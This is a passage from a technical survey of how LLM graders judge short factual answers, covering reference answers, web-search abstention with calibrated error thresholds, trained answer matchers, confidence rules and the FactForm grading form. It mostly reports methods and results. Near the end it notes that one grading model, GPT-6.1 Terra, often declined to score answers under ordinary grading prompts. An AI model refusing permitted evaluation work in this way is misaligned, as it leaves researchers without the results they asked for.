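The gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers doubled, from 1.59 points to 3.30, when the prompt included the reference. But the comparison favours the reference in two ways. The right answers were copies of the reference, so the grader only had to recognise identical text. The rubric also changed, from how truthful the candidate was to how consistent it was with the reference. The fall in the ratings of wrong answers is better evidence that the reference helped, since those answers were not copies of anything in the prompt.

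Guerra and colleagues mainly studied *peer context*, the answers of other participants that a grader may see when several models work on a question together. A model answered a question, then answered it again after reading responses from six named people, who were all right, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. Graders, who never had a reference answer, rated the second answer both with and without seeing the six responses.

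The responses changed the ratings of identical answers, in opposite directions for different graders. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ones when they were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5 7B barely reacted. The analysis doesn't check whether the rated answer agreed with the six people, so it can't show whether a grader followed the crowd or turned against it. It also leaves open whether a reference would have made the graders ignore the crowd. Even with the responses hidden, the four open models agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235. (This measure resembles kappa but allows more than two raters.)

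Better evidence helps more. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares graders by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong ones. Guessing gives 0.5. A grader scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with a text containing relevant knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference. The paper warns that part of the reference's lead is mechanical because, as in Guerra's test, a right answer repeats the reference. The supporting text alone closed about three quarters of the gap, so a web search is a natural thing to try when no reference exists.

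### Judge from memory, search, or decline

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, combine search with the option of giving no verdict. Their earlier system, *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), already graded answers with the help of web searches, but it could not limit the share of wrong verdicts. The new one works in three steps:

1. The grader reads the question and the candidate and returns "True" or "False" from its own knowledge. If it is certain enough, the system accepts the verdict.
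2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question and adds the titles and snippets of the top three results to the prompt. The grader judges again, and the system accepts the new verdict if the grader is now certain enough.
3. If it is still uncertain, the system abstains and marks the answer for human review.

To measure certainty, the system reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "True" and "False" at the point where it gives its verdict. If *p* is the probability of "True", the uncertainty is the entropy:

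*U* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

A grader that gives "True" a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06. At 0.70 the entropy is 0.61, and at 0.50 it reaches its maximum of 0.69. Calculating entropy this way takes only one run of the model, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

Entropy cannot detect a confident mistake. When the candidate answer to who voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants* was Steve Carell, Qwen3-14B accepted it from memory as "a well-documented fact". It rejected the answer after reading search results that named Johnny Depp. If its entropy on the first attempt had been low enough, the system would not have searched and would have kept the wrong verdict, much as the two-model vote never sent shared errors to the tie-breaker.

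Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and PopQA. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1 70B answered them, and four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters graded the answers. Grading from memory was often poor. Qwen3-8B correctly graded only 44% of its own PopQA answers, which is worse than chance, as one would expect if it approved its own mistakes. Llama-3.1 8B correctly graded 68% of the same answers. With search results, both reached 88%.

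### How the thresholds are set

The system needs two thresholds, *t*₁ for verdicts from memory and *t*₂ for verdicts after a search. Badshah and colleagues choose them using *calibration data*, which are answers already labelled right or wrong. In the main experiments, they used half of each dataset's 2,000 answers for calibration and the other half for testing.

The grader first judges every calibration answer both ways. For each possible pair of thresholds, the program then counts how many verdicts the system would have accepted and how many of those were wrong. Suppose one pair accepts 600 verdicts, of which 90 are wrong. The observed error rate is 15%, but the true rate could be higher. The standard *Clopper–Pearson bound* (1934) gives the highest true rate that would still produce 90 or fewer errors at least 5% of the time, which here is about 17.6%. This pair therefore passes if the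 user's limit is 20% but fails if it is 15%. Among the pairs that pass, the program picks the one that accepts the most verdicts.

Meeting a strict limit takes many verdicts, nearly all of them correct. Even with no errors, a pair must accept at least 59 calibration answers before the bound falls below 5%.

### What the guarantee promises

If the pair of thresholds is fixed in advance, then with at least 95% probability over the choice of calibration data, the error rate among accepted verdicts is no higher than the user's limit. This guarantee covers accepted verdicts as a group, so the error rate for any one type of question could be much higher.

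The guarantee also counts lenient and strict errors together. If all of a system's errors were lenient, it could meet a 20% limit and still overstate a model's accuracy on the graded answers by 20 points. The guarantee doesn't cover answers on which the system abstains, and leaving those out can bias a score just as leaving out answers that a panel disputes can.

The proof assumes that the calibration answers and the new ones are independent draws from the same source, so a new model under test, a new grader or a different kind of question requires fresh calibration. The web evidence must also stay as good as it was during calibration. To test this, Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. More than half of the combined links had changed, but with the old thresholds the average error rate stayed under the limit and coverage moved by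 six points at most.

The bound is valid only for a pair of thresholds chosen beforehand, but in the main experiments the program searches through many pairs and keeps the one that looks best on the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration answers there can be a million pairs, and some will pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and test a corrected version, which divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of pairs.

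The table shows the *coverage*, the share of answers that receive a verdict, when Qwen3-8B grades its own answers with a 20% error limit.

| Dataset | Memory only | With search | With search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The correction reduces coverage only slightly on TriviaQA and PopQA but removes most of it on the other two datasets. With a 10% limit, however, it cuts coverage on PopQA from 87% to zero. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too cautious because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers. Their argument is reasonable, and a better correction would probably recover much of the lost coverage. The full proof does not yet apply to the coverage in the third column.

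The average error rate stayed at or below the limit for all 32 combinations of grader, model and dataset. Each average is over 100 random splits of the same answers, so it doesn't show how often a single calibration would have exceeded the limit.

### How many answers get a verdict

A 20% error limit is loose. In the sixty-combination study, the ten graders that had reference answers were wrong on about 3.5% of verdicts, even though the questions were much harder. The next table shows results under tighter limits when Qwen3-14B, the largest grader, grades answers from Qwen3-8B.

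| Error limit | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0% | 19% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 5% | 89% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 56% | 100% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 81% | 100% | 86% |

With the limit at 5%, the system leaves most answers ungraded. Coverage is also lower when the model under test is stronger. With the limit at 20%, the same grader gave a verdict on 51% of Llama-3.1 70B's answers to Natural Questions and 53% of its answers to HotpotQA.

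A better measure of uncertainty could help. Badshah and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to predict from the grader's internal state whether its verdict was right. When Qwen3-8B graded its own answers on PopQA, the adapter raised coverage at the 5% limit from zero to 71%, but coverage reached only 2% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

How much the search results themselves contribute is less clear. In one control, the grader received the second prompt with the search results left blank. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA at the 20% limit, coverage rose from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% with the results. About three quarters of the gain therefore came without any evidence, and on TriviaQA about 60% did. Badshah and colleagues write that the controls without retrieval reached at most 7% on HotpotQA, which overlooks this control's 57%.

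This may be because the first prompt made the grader too willing to accept answers. That prompt includes one worked example, in which the candidate is correct and the verdict is "True". The second has no example and tells the grader to answer "False" if the search results contradict the candidate. More search results did not help either. When Qwen3-8B graded Llama-3.1 70B's answers to PopQA, going from three results to nine lowered coverage from 48% to 36%.

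### The labels behind the guarantee

All these error rates depend on the labels in the calibration and test data. Badshah and colleagues describe the method as calibrated on human labels, but in the experiments the labels came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that compared each candidate with the reference answers. The guarantee therefore limits how often the grader disagrees with Qwen2.5-7B, and limits factual errors only to the extent that the model's labels are correct.

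Suppose the system accepts 1,000 verdicts, 150 of them disagree with the labels, and 50 of the labels are wrong. The apparent error rate is 15%. If the grader was right each time the label was wrong, it made only 100 real errors, or 10%. If it made the same mistakes as the labeller, it made 200, or 20%. Shared mistakes are a concern here because three of the four graders are also Qwen models.

Badshah and colleagues report no human check of the labels. Krumdick and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references and found that its agreement with their annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.54 to 0.78. The finance questions in that test needed longer answers, so the model should do better on trivia, but it is not an obvious choice to decide which answers are correct.

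Coverage can depend heavily on the labeller. When Qwen3-14B graded Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions with a 20% limit on the error rate, coverage was 81% with labels from Qwen2.5-7B, 11% with exact match, and zero with a rule that accepts a candidate if it shares enough words with a reference. The measured error rate stayed under the limit with all three sets of labels, even though they often differ on which answers are right. The guarantee can therefore hold for any consistent labelling method, even if many of its labels are wrong.

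The labels also record agreement with the reference, while the grader uses current web pages to judge factual correctness. One of the paper's examples asks which North African country's flag is just the colour green, with Libya as the reference answer. Libya replaced that flag in 2011. If a candidate pointed this out and the grader accepted it after a search, that judgement would count as an error under the labels. Enough cases like this would lead to stricter calibrated thresholds, and the grader would abstain more often even though its judgements were correct.

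Human labels for factual correctness would solve both problems, and they are the obvious source where no references exist. But 1,000 labelled answers are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about three points without a grader. For a benchmark score, that estimate is more precise than one based on verdicts of which up to a fifth may be wrong. The system is more useful when someone needs a verdict on each answer, for example to decide which of a chatbot's replies a person should check.

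## FactForm: reference matching combined with retrieved evidence

Most benchmarks have reference answers, but the lists are often incomplete. A grader can use the references when they are enough to judge an answer and look for other evidence when they aren't. Feng and colleagues built the grader FactForm to work this way, after measuring how often a correct answer looks wrong because it doesn't match the references.

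### Correct answers missing from the references

FactForm was tested on EVOUNA, a dataset that Wang and colleagues published in 2023 for evaluating graders. It contains answers from five systems to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. The systems are GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bing Chat and FiD, an older system that retrieves passages. Wang and colleagues removed unusable reference answers, such as a single bracket where the reference should have named the season in which a television character dies, and then labelled the systems' answers by hand.

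EVOUNA's labels show whether an answer agrees with the reference, even where the reference is false. When Feng and colleagues had people check a sample for factual correctness, about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong. So a match with the reference is strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

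One question asks for the largest city in Ohio. "Columbus" counts as incorrect because the references name Cleveland, which Columbus has since overtaken. Another asks where in Australia the character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The candidate answer is "Melbourne", and the references give Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne.

Newer benchmarks have similar gaps. *Bathys* (2026), a report on search agents, lists misspelled references in BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. It also describes a question whose reference is the actor Rishi Kapoor, although Matthew Modine fits too. In *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), one grader gave each of 1,044 answers two grades, one for agreement with the reference and one for support from the source text. The grades differed on 179 answers, and for 98 of these the source only partly supported the reference.

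Some researchers have responded by comparing answers with references less rigidly. *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024), which builds on EVOUNA, argues that a valid answer need not be equivalent to the reference and replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a graded score. Yotkova and colleagues turn the answer and the reference into statements and estimate how far each implies the other. These methods can give credit for an answer that is vaguer or more detailed than the reference, but they cannot confirm a different answer that is also true, because they use only the reference.

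Changing the prompt improved grading only some of the time. Wang and colleagues tested several prompts on EVOUNA with GPT-3.5 as the grader. Chain of thought raised agreement with the human labels by about 11 points on Bing Chat's long answers but lowered it by about 3 points on FiD's short ones. On the Bing Chat answers, four worked examples raised agreement by about 6 points, and asking for reasons lowered it by about 14. None of the prompts did as well as the contains rule on those answers.

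### BEM and PEDANTS, two small trained matchers

Researchers can also train a small model to recognise equivalent answers. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) trained BEM ("BERT matching") from Google's early language model BERT. They used judgments from human raters who compared reference answers with answers that systems had copied from a passage. The raters accepted a system's answer if it conveyed at least as much relevant information as the reference and added nothing misleading or superfluous.

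BEM learned from 9,090 of these comparisons. It agreed with the raters on about 90% of new pairs with different wording, compared with 83% for the best threshold on token F1, a measure of word overlap. BEM's training answers were all copied from a text, and Bulian and colleagues warn that it generally accepts an answer with extra detail, such as a middle name or a more exact date, even if the detail might be invented.

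*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts seven rules from quiz competitions, including one on how specific an answer must be. For example, if the reference answer for the Eiffel Tower's location is "France", then "Europe" is wrong. GPT-4 helped generate and label the training examples. One simple classifier predicts the type of question, another predicts which rule applies, and a third combines their outputs with word overlap to predict whether the answer is correct.

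PEDANTS takes up 5 megabytes and grades 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor. GPT-4 took 140 minutes to do the same job and cost about $120. But PEDANTS stores almost no knowledge in its parameters, so if it has not seen a pair of synonyms such as "cold" and "chilly" in training, it relies on word overlap.

### Choosing a confidence rule with faulty labels

Grading errors affect the adjustment of model confidence as well as benchmark scores. A model can state how likely its answer is to be correct, and a system can withhold answers with low confidence. Since models often overstate their confidence, developers adjust it using answers already labelled correct or incorrect. A *Platt map* adjusts it with an S-shaped curve, and an *isotonic map* uses a step function that never decreases. The simplest alternative assigns every answer the same confidence.

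Feng and colleagues call each of these options, including the unadjusted confidence, a *confidence rule*. They choose the rule with the lowest *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). For a confidence of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if the answer is correct and 0.64 if it is incorrect.

In a pilot study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B answered questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The researchers used exact-match labels to fit the maps and choose the rules, then tested the chosen rules on 141 other answers. The rules' Brier score was 0.239 better than that of the raw confidence when scored against exact-match labels, but 0.103 worse when scored against human labels (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166).

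Exact match rejected many correct answers, so the models appeared to be right 48% of the time instead of 82%, and their justified high confidence looked like overconfidence.

If a system shows only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, it withholds 57 more correct answers per 100 with the chosen rules than with the raw confidence, but only 8 more wrong ones. Lowering the threshold would restore many of the correct answers but not remove the whole disadvantage. When the thresholds were set so that both approaches accepted about the same number of answers, the chosen rules accepted 17 wrong answers and the raw confidence accepted 11.

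### Why one grading error can favour the wrong rule

Suppose two rules give an answer confidences *a* and *b*, and its label is *L*. The difference between their squared errors is:

(*a* − *L*)² − (*b* − *L*)² = *a*² − *b*² − 2*L*(*a* − *b*)

A negative result favours the first rule. Now replace the human label *Y* with a grader's score *s*. The terms *a*² and *b*² stay the same, so the difference changes by:

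−2(*a* − *b*)(*s* − *Y*)

The average of this quantity over all the answers is exactly how far the grader shifts the Brier comparison.

In the paper's example, exact match rejects a correct answer that has a raw confidence of 1.00 and a confidence of 0.72 after the isotonic map. With the human label, the squared errors are 0.0784 for the isotonic map and 0 for the raw confidence, so the raw confidence is better by 0.0784. With the exact-match label, they are 0.5184 and 1, so the isotonic map looks better by 0.4816. The total shift towards the isotonic map is 0.56, which matches the formula: −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56.

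A grading error has no effect if both rules give the answer the same confidence, and its effect grows with the difference between the two confidences. In the pilot, exact match wrongly rejected 48 correct answers and made no other errors. Those 48 errors shifted the average comparison by 0.342, which implies that the chosen rules gave those answers about 0.50 less confidence, on average, than the models had stated.

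A grader's error rate alone doesn't show whether it will lead to the wrong choice of rule. One LLM grader with a five-point scale always led to the wrong rule for Qwen's TriviaQA answers. When Feng and colleagues randomly redistributed its errors among answers with the same human label, the grades led to the wrong rule only 8.2% of the time.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) had proved a related result for AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Grading errors unrelated to a model's confidence only add noise to AUROC, but errors that share a cause with the confidence favour some confidence measures over others. Answer length is one such cause, because some word-overlap measures penalise long answers and some confidence measures also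 rate them lower. The Brier score is more fragile in one respect, because even strict grading errors that occur at random favour whichever rule is less confident overall.

Researchers can exploit this sensitivity, deliberately or not. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, looked for the correctness measure that gave each confidence method its best result. One method, which uses only the least probable word or word fragment in an answer, reached the top three in 12.5% of comparisons based on several LLM graders, but in 50% with the most favourable measure. The paper recommends averaging results over several graders, though this doesn't remove errors that the graders share. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the way researchers measure confidence also changed the comparison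 between methods, even when the answers and labels stayed fixed.

The reversal in the pilot may not be typical. When Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure with 255 new questions, they selected an isotonic map using exact match, by which it appeared 0.121 better than the raw confidence. By human labels the map was 0.017 worse, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.060, which includes zero. The interval excludes zero only if the 32 refusals count as failures. The effect had the same direction both times, but its size remains uncertain.

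### How FactForm grades an answer

FactForm first prepares a short factual note for each question. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches, and a program collects about 4,000 characters of relevant passages. The model then summarises the facts that answer the question, or reports that the passages don't contain them. It does not see the candidate answer at this stage, so a wrong answer cannot influence the search, and the same note can be used to grade every answer to that question. However, the model may include its own guess at the answer in a search, so its parametric knowledge can still affect what it finds.

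The grader then receives the question, references, note and candidate. In a single call, it fills in a form with five fields, skipping any that don't apply:

1. **Commitment.** Does the candidate give one answer, several alternatives or none?
2. **Reference relation.** Is the answer equivalent to a reference, more specific, less precise ("coarser"), partial or different?
3. **Note verdict.** If the answer is coarser, partial or different, does the note support it, contradict it or leave the matter open ("silent")?
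4. **Knowledge verdict.** If the answer is different and the note is silent, is it correct according to the grader's own knowledge?
5. **Material error.** Does the candidate include a false statement about the very thing the question asks?

A program converts these choices into a score:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| No substantive answer | 0 |
| Several alternatives | 0.25 |
| Equivalent to a reference, or more specific | 1 |
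| No reference match, note supports the answer | 1 |
| No reference match, note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Coarser, note silent | 0.85 |
| Partial, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different, note silent, grader believes it is correct | 0.75 |
| Different, note silent, grader is unsure | 0.5 |
| Different, note silent, grader believes it is incorrect | 0 |

A material error multiplies the score by 0.25. The result is the form score, *B*. The grader also estimates the probability *h* that a careful human fact-checker would accept the answer. The final score is:

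*s* = 0.9*B* + 0.1*h*

Suppose a question asks for an exact date and the candidate gives only the year. The answer agrees with the reference but is less specific. If the note does not address the answer and there is no material error, *B* is 0.85. With *h* = 0.7, the final score is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.835. A material error would reduce *B* to 0.2125 and the final score to about 0.26.

The form can produce only a few different values, so the small contribution from *h* separates answers that would otherwise tie. Every path through the form ends in a score, so an answer is graded even when the grader is uncertain, whereas the system of Badshah and colleagues that can abstain would leave it ungraded.

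FactForm accepts an answer if it matches a reference or if the retrieved evidence supports it. In the goalkeeper example, with the false reference Jens Lehmann, it would probably give high scores to both Lehmann and the true answer, Buffon. Accepting either kind of support is a reasonable compromise when references are usually true but incomplete. It is unsuitable for measuring strict agreement with the reference, and it offers little protection against false references.

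### The test on 998 new answers

Feng and colleagues developed FactForm on 624 answers, fixed its prompt and score table, and then tested it on 998 others from EVOUNA. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash graded the answers. They sealed all the scores and set the criteria for success before anyone labelled the new answers.

Two people labelled 400 of the answers, looking up the facts without seeing the references or scores, and a third person settled their disagreements. The 400 consisted of all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three LLM graders that saw only the references, plus 233 chosen at random from the rest. The randomly chosen answers were given more weight in the results to account for those left unlabelled. The final labels were 272 correct, 112 incorrect and 16 refusals or undecidable cases.

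Since FactForm gives scores between 0 and 1, the *lenient error* here is the average score of the wrong answers, and the *strict error* is the average amount by which correct answers fall short of 1. The *balanced error* is the mean of the two.

| Grader | Balanced error | Lenient error | Strict error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.416 | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 0.368 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.806 |
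| BEM | 0.274 | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.241 | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.850 |
| Contains rule | 0.171 | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.829 |
| LLM, five-point scale | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.930 |
| LLM, score from 0 to 1 | 0.116 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.921 |
| LLM, correct or incorrect | 0.112 | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.985 |

FactForm's balanced error was 0.035 lower (95% interval 0.019 to 0.050) than that of the best alternative, the binary LLM grader. All of the gain came from fewer strict errors. FactForm was more lenient than the binary grader, giving wrong answers an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027.

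BEM's high lenient error contrasts with an earlier check in *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a benchmark of questions about images, where BEM was stricter than a human judge on 3% of answers and more lenient on only 1%. Those answers came from people in a user study, whereas language models often put a wrong name in a fluent sentence that repeats the question. BEM may mistake such a sentence for the reference answer with added detail.

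The annotators found it hard to label the answers on which the graders disagreed. Their kappa was 0.50 on those 167 answers and 0.85 on the random ones. But FactForm has a lower balanced error than the binary grader whichever annotator's labels decide the disputed cases. With the first annotator's labels, the error is 0.101 for FactForm and 0.126 for the binary grader. With the second's, it is 0.085 and 0.128.

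### Which answers produced the gain

About half of the test answers had the EVOUNA label "incorrect", whereas only about a fifth of the whole dataset does. This gave FactForm unusually many chances to rescue correct answers that the references miss. The published averages are enough to work out the approximate error on each kind of answer:

| Answer | EVOUNA label | Share of test | Share of EVOUNA | FactForm's error | Binary grader's error |
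|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 50% | 75% | 0.03 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 14% | 6% | 0.27 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 33% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Wrong | Correct | 2% | 4% | 0.46 | 0.31–0.33 |

As intended, FactForm's largest advantage is on correct answers that don't match the references. It is weakest on wrong answers that EVOUNA counts as correct, because it normally gives full marks to an answer that matches a false reference without checking the note. The row for these wrong answers is based on very few examples.

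If these errors stayed the same on EVOUNA's natural mix of answers, both graders would have a balanced error of about 0.09, so FactForm's measured lead depends heavily on the sampling. FactForm would still produce the more accurate benchmark score, because most of the answers are correct and it rejects fewer of the correct ones. It would understate the five systems' average accuracy by about 2 points, compared with 7 or 8 for the binary grader.

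### What the evidence added

The LLM graders in the comparison were told to use only the references, while the human labels recorded whether answers were factually correct. This put the graders at a disadvantage similar to GPT-4's in the panel experiments.

Without the note, FactForm still had a balanced error of 0.087 and kept about 0.025 of its 0.035 lead over the binary grader. Much of its advantage therefore doesn't require a search. The grader can instead use its parametric knowledge, which the competing prompts did not allow.

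The note reduced the binary grader's balanced error from 0.112 to 0.095 and lowered the other two LLM graders' errors to 0.096 and 0.097. The form also helped, since the same model had a balanced error of 0.092 when it received the same information and rules but returned only a probability. The exact numbers in the score table mattered little, as 729 alternative tables gave balanced errors between 0.073 and 0.081.

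Someone with a working binary grader could therefore get about half the improvement by adding a factual note to its prompt. With two runs per answer, FactForm costs about $0.0034 per answer and a reference-based LLM grader about $0.0008.

### Where FactForm goes wrong

For 212 of the 998 questions, the retrieved passages were not enough to determine the answer. FactForm's balanced error on these questions was 0.096, compared with 0.132 to 0.151 for the reference-based LLM graders.

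A misleading note can do more harm than a missing one. One question asks which number on the Beaufort wind scale is a gale. The reference is 8 and the candidate answer was 9. The note loosely described a gale as forces 8 and 9, so FactForm gave the wrong answer a score of 0.98, although simple comparison with the reference would have rejected it. Wikipedia can also be out of date, thin on a subject or deliberately falsified, and FactForm consults no other source.

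FactForm can also misinterpret good evidence. One question asked which team has the nickname "Black Caps", and a system answered "New Zealand Cricket". The reference answer was the New Zealand national cricket team, and the annotators accepted the system's answer. FactForm gave it a score of 0.02 because it treated the organisation and its team as different things.

When neither the references nor the note settles an answer, FactForm relies on the grader's parametric knowledge, so it has the same weakness as any grader without references. This happened for about 13% of answers, after weighting to represent the full test. The grader usually judged these answers incorrect, and about one in ten of those rejections was a mistake.

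### Results with another model, and the lack of replications

When Feng and colleagues repeated the grading with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm no longer had the lower balanced error. GPT-6.1 Terra often declined to score answers under the competing prompts. On the 285 labelled answers that it scored with every method, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the reference-based graders, though the intervals for these differences include zero. FactForm ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.982 against 0.949 to 0.970.

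Most of these answers were uncontested, and DeepSeek's results on uncontested answers were also close, at 0.054 for FactForm and 0.056 to 0.059 for the others. The test with Terra therefore neither shows nor rules out an advantage for FactForm on harder answers.

FactForm's scores also differed more between the two models, by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.021 for the five-point grader and 0.020 for the 0-to-1 grader. Almost all of this difference came from 4.4% of the answers, on which one different choice in the form could turn a high score into a low one. Between two runs with DeepSeek, FactForm's scores differed by only 0.014 on average, slightly less than those of the other LLM graders.

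There is also no independent evidence that FactForm leads to better confidence rules. Selecting rules by its grades gave the best rule in the pilot and on the 255 later questions, but the researchers had used those answers to develop FactForm. On the 998 new answers, a Platt map was slightly better than the other rules when scored against human labels. Selecting by FactForm's grades, or by those of six of the eight other graders, gave the isotonic map instead, whose Brier score was only 0.002 worse than the Platt map's. Selecting by the other two, exact match and token F1, gave a constant confidence, which was 0.042 worse than the Platt map.

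The team that designed FactForm ran all the tests of it, and the annotators were volunteers who were colleagues or acquaintances of the researchers. The team sealed the scores before labelling, which makes it less likely that they adjusted the method to suit the results. No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the method has not been tested on long answers or in languages other than English.
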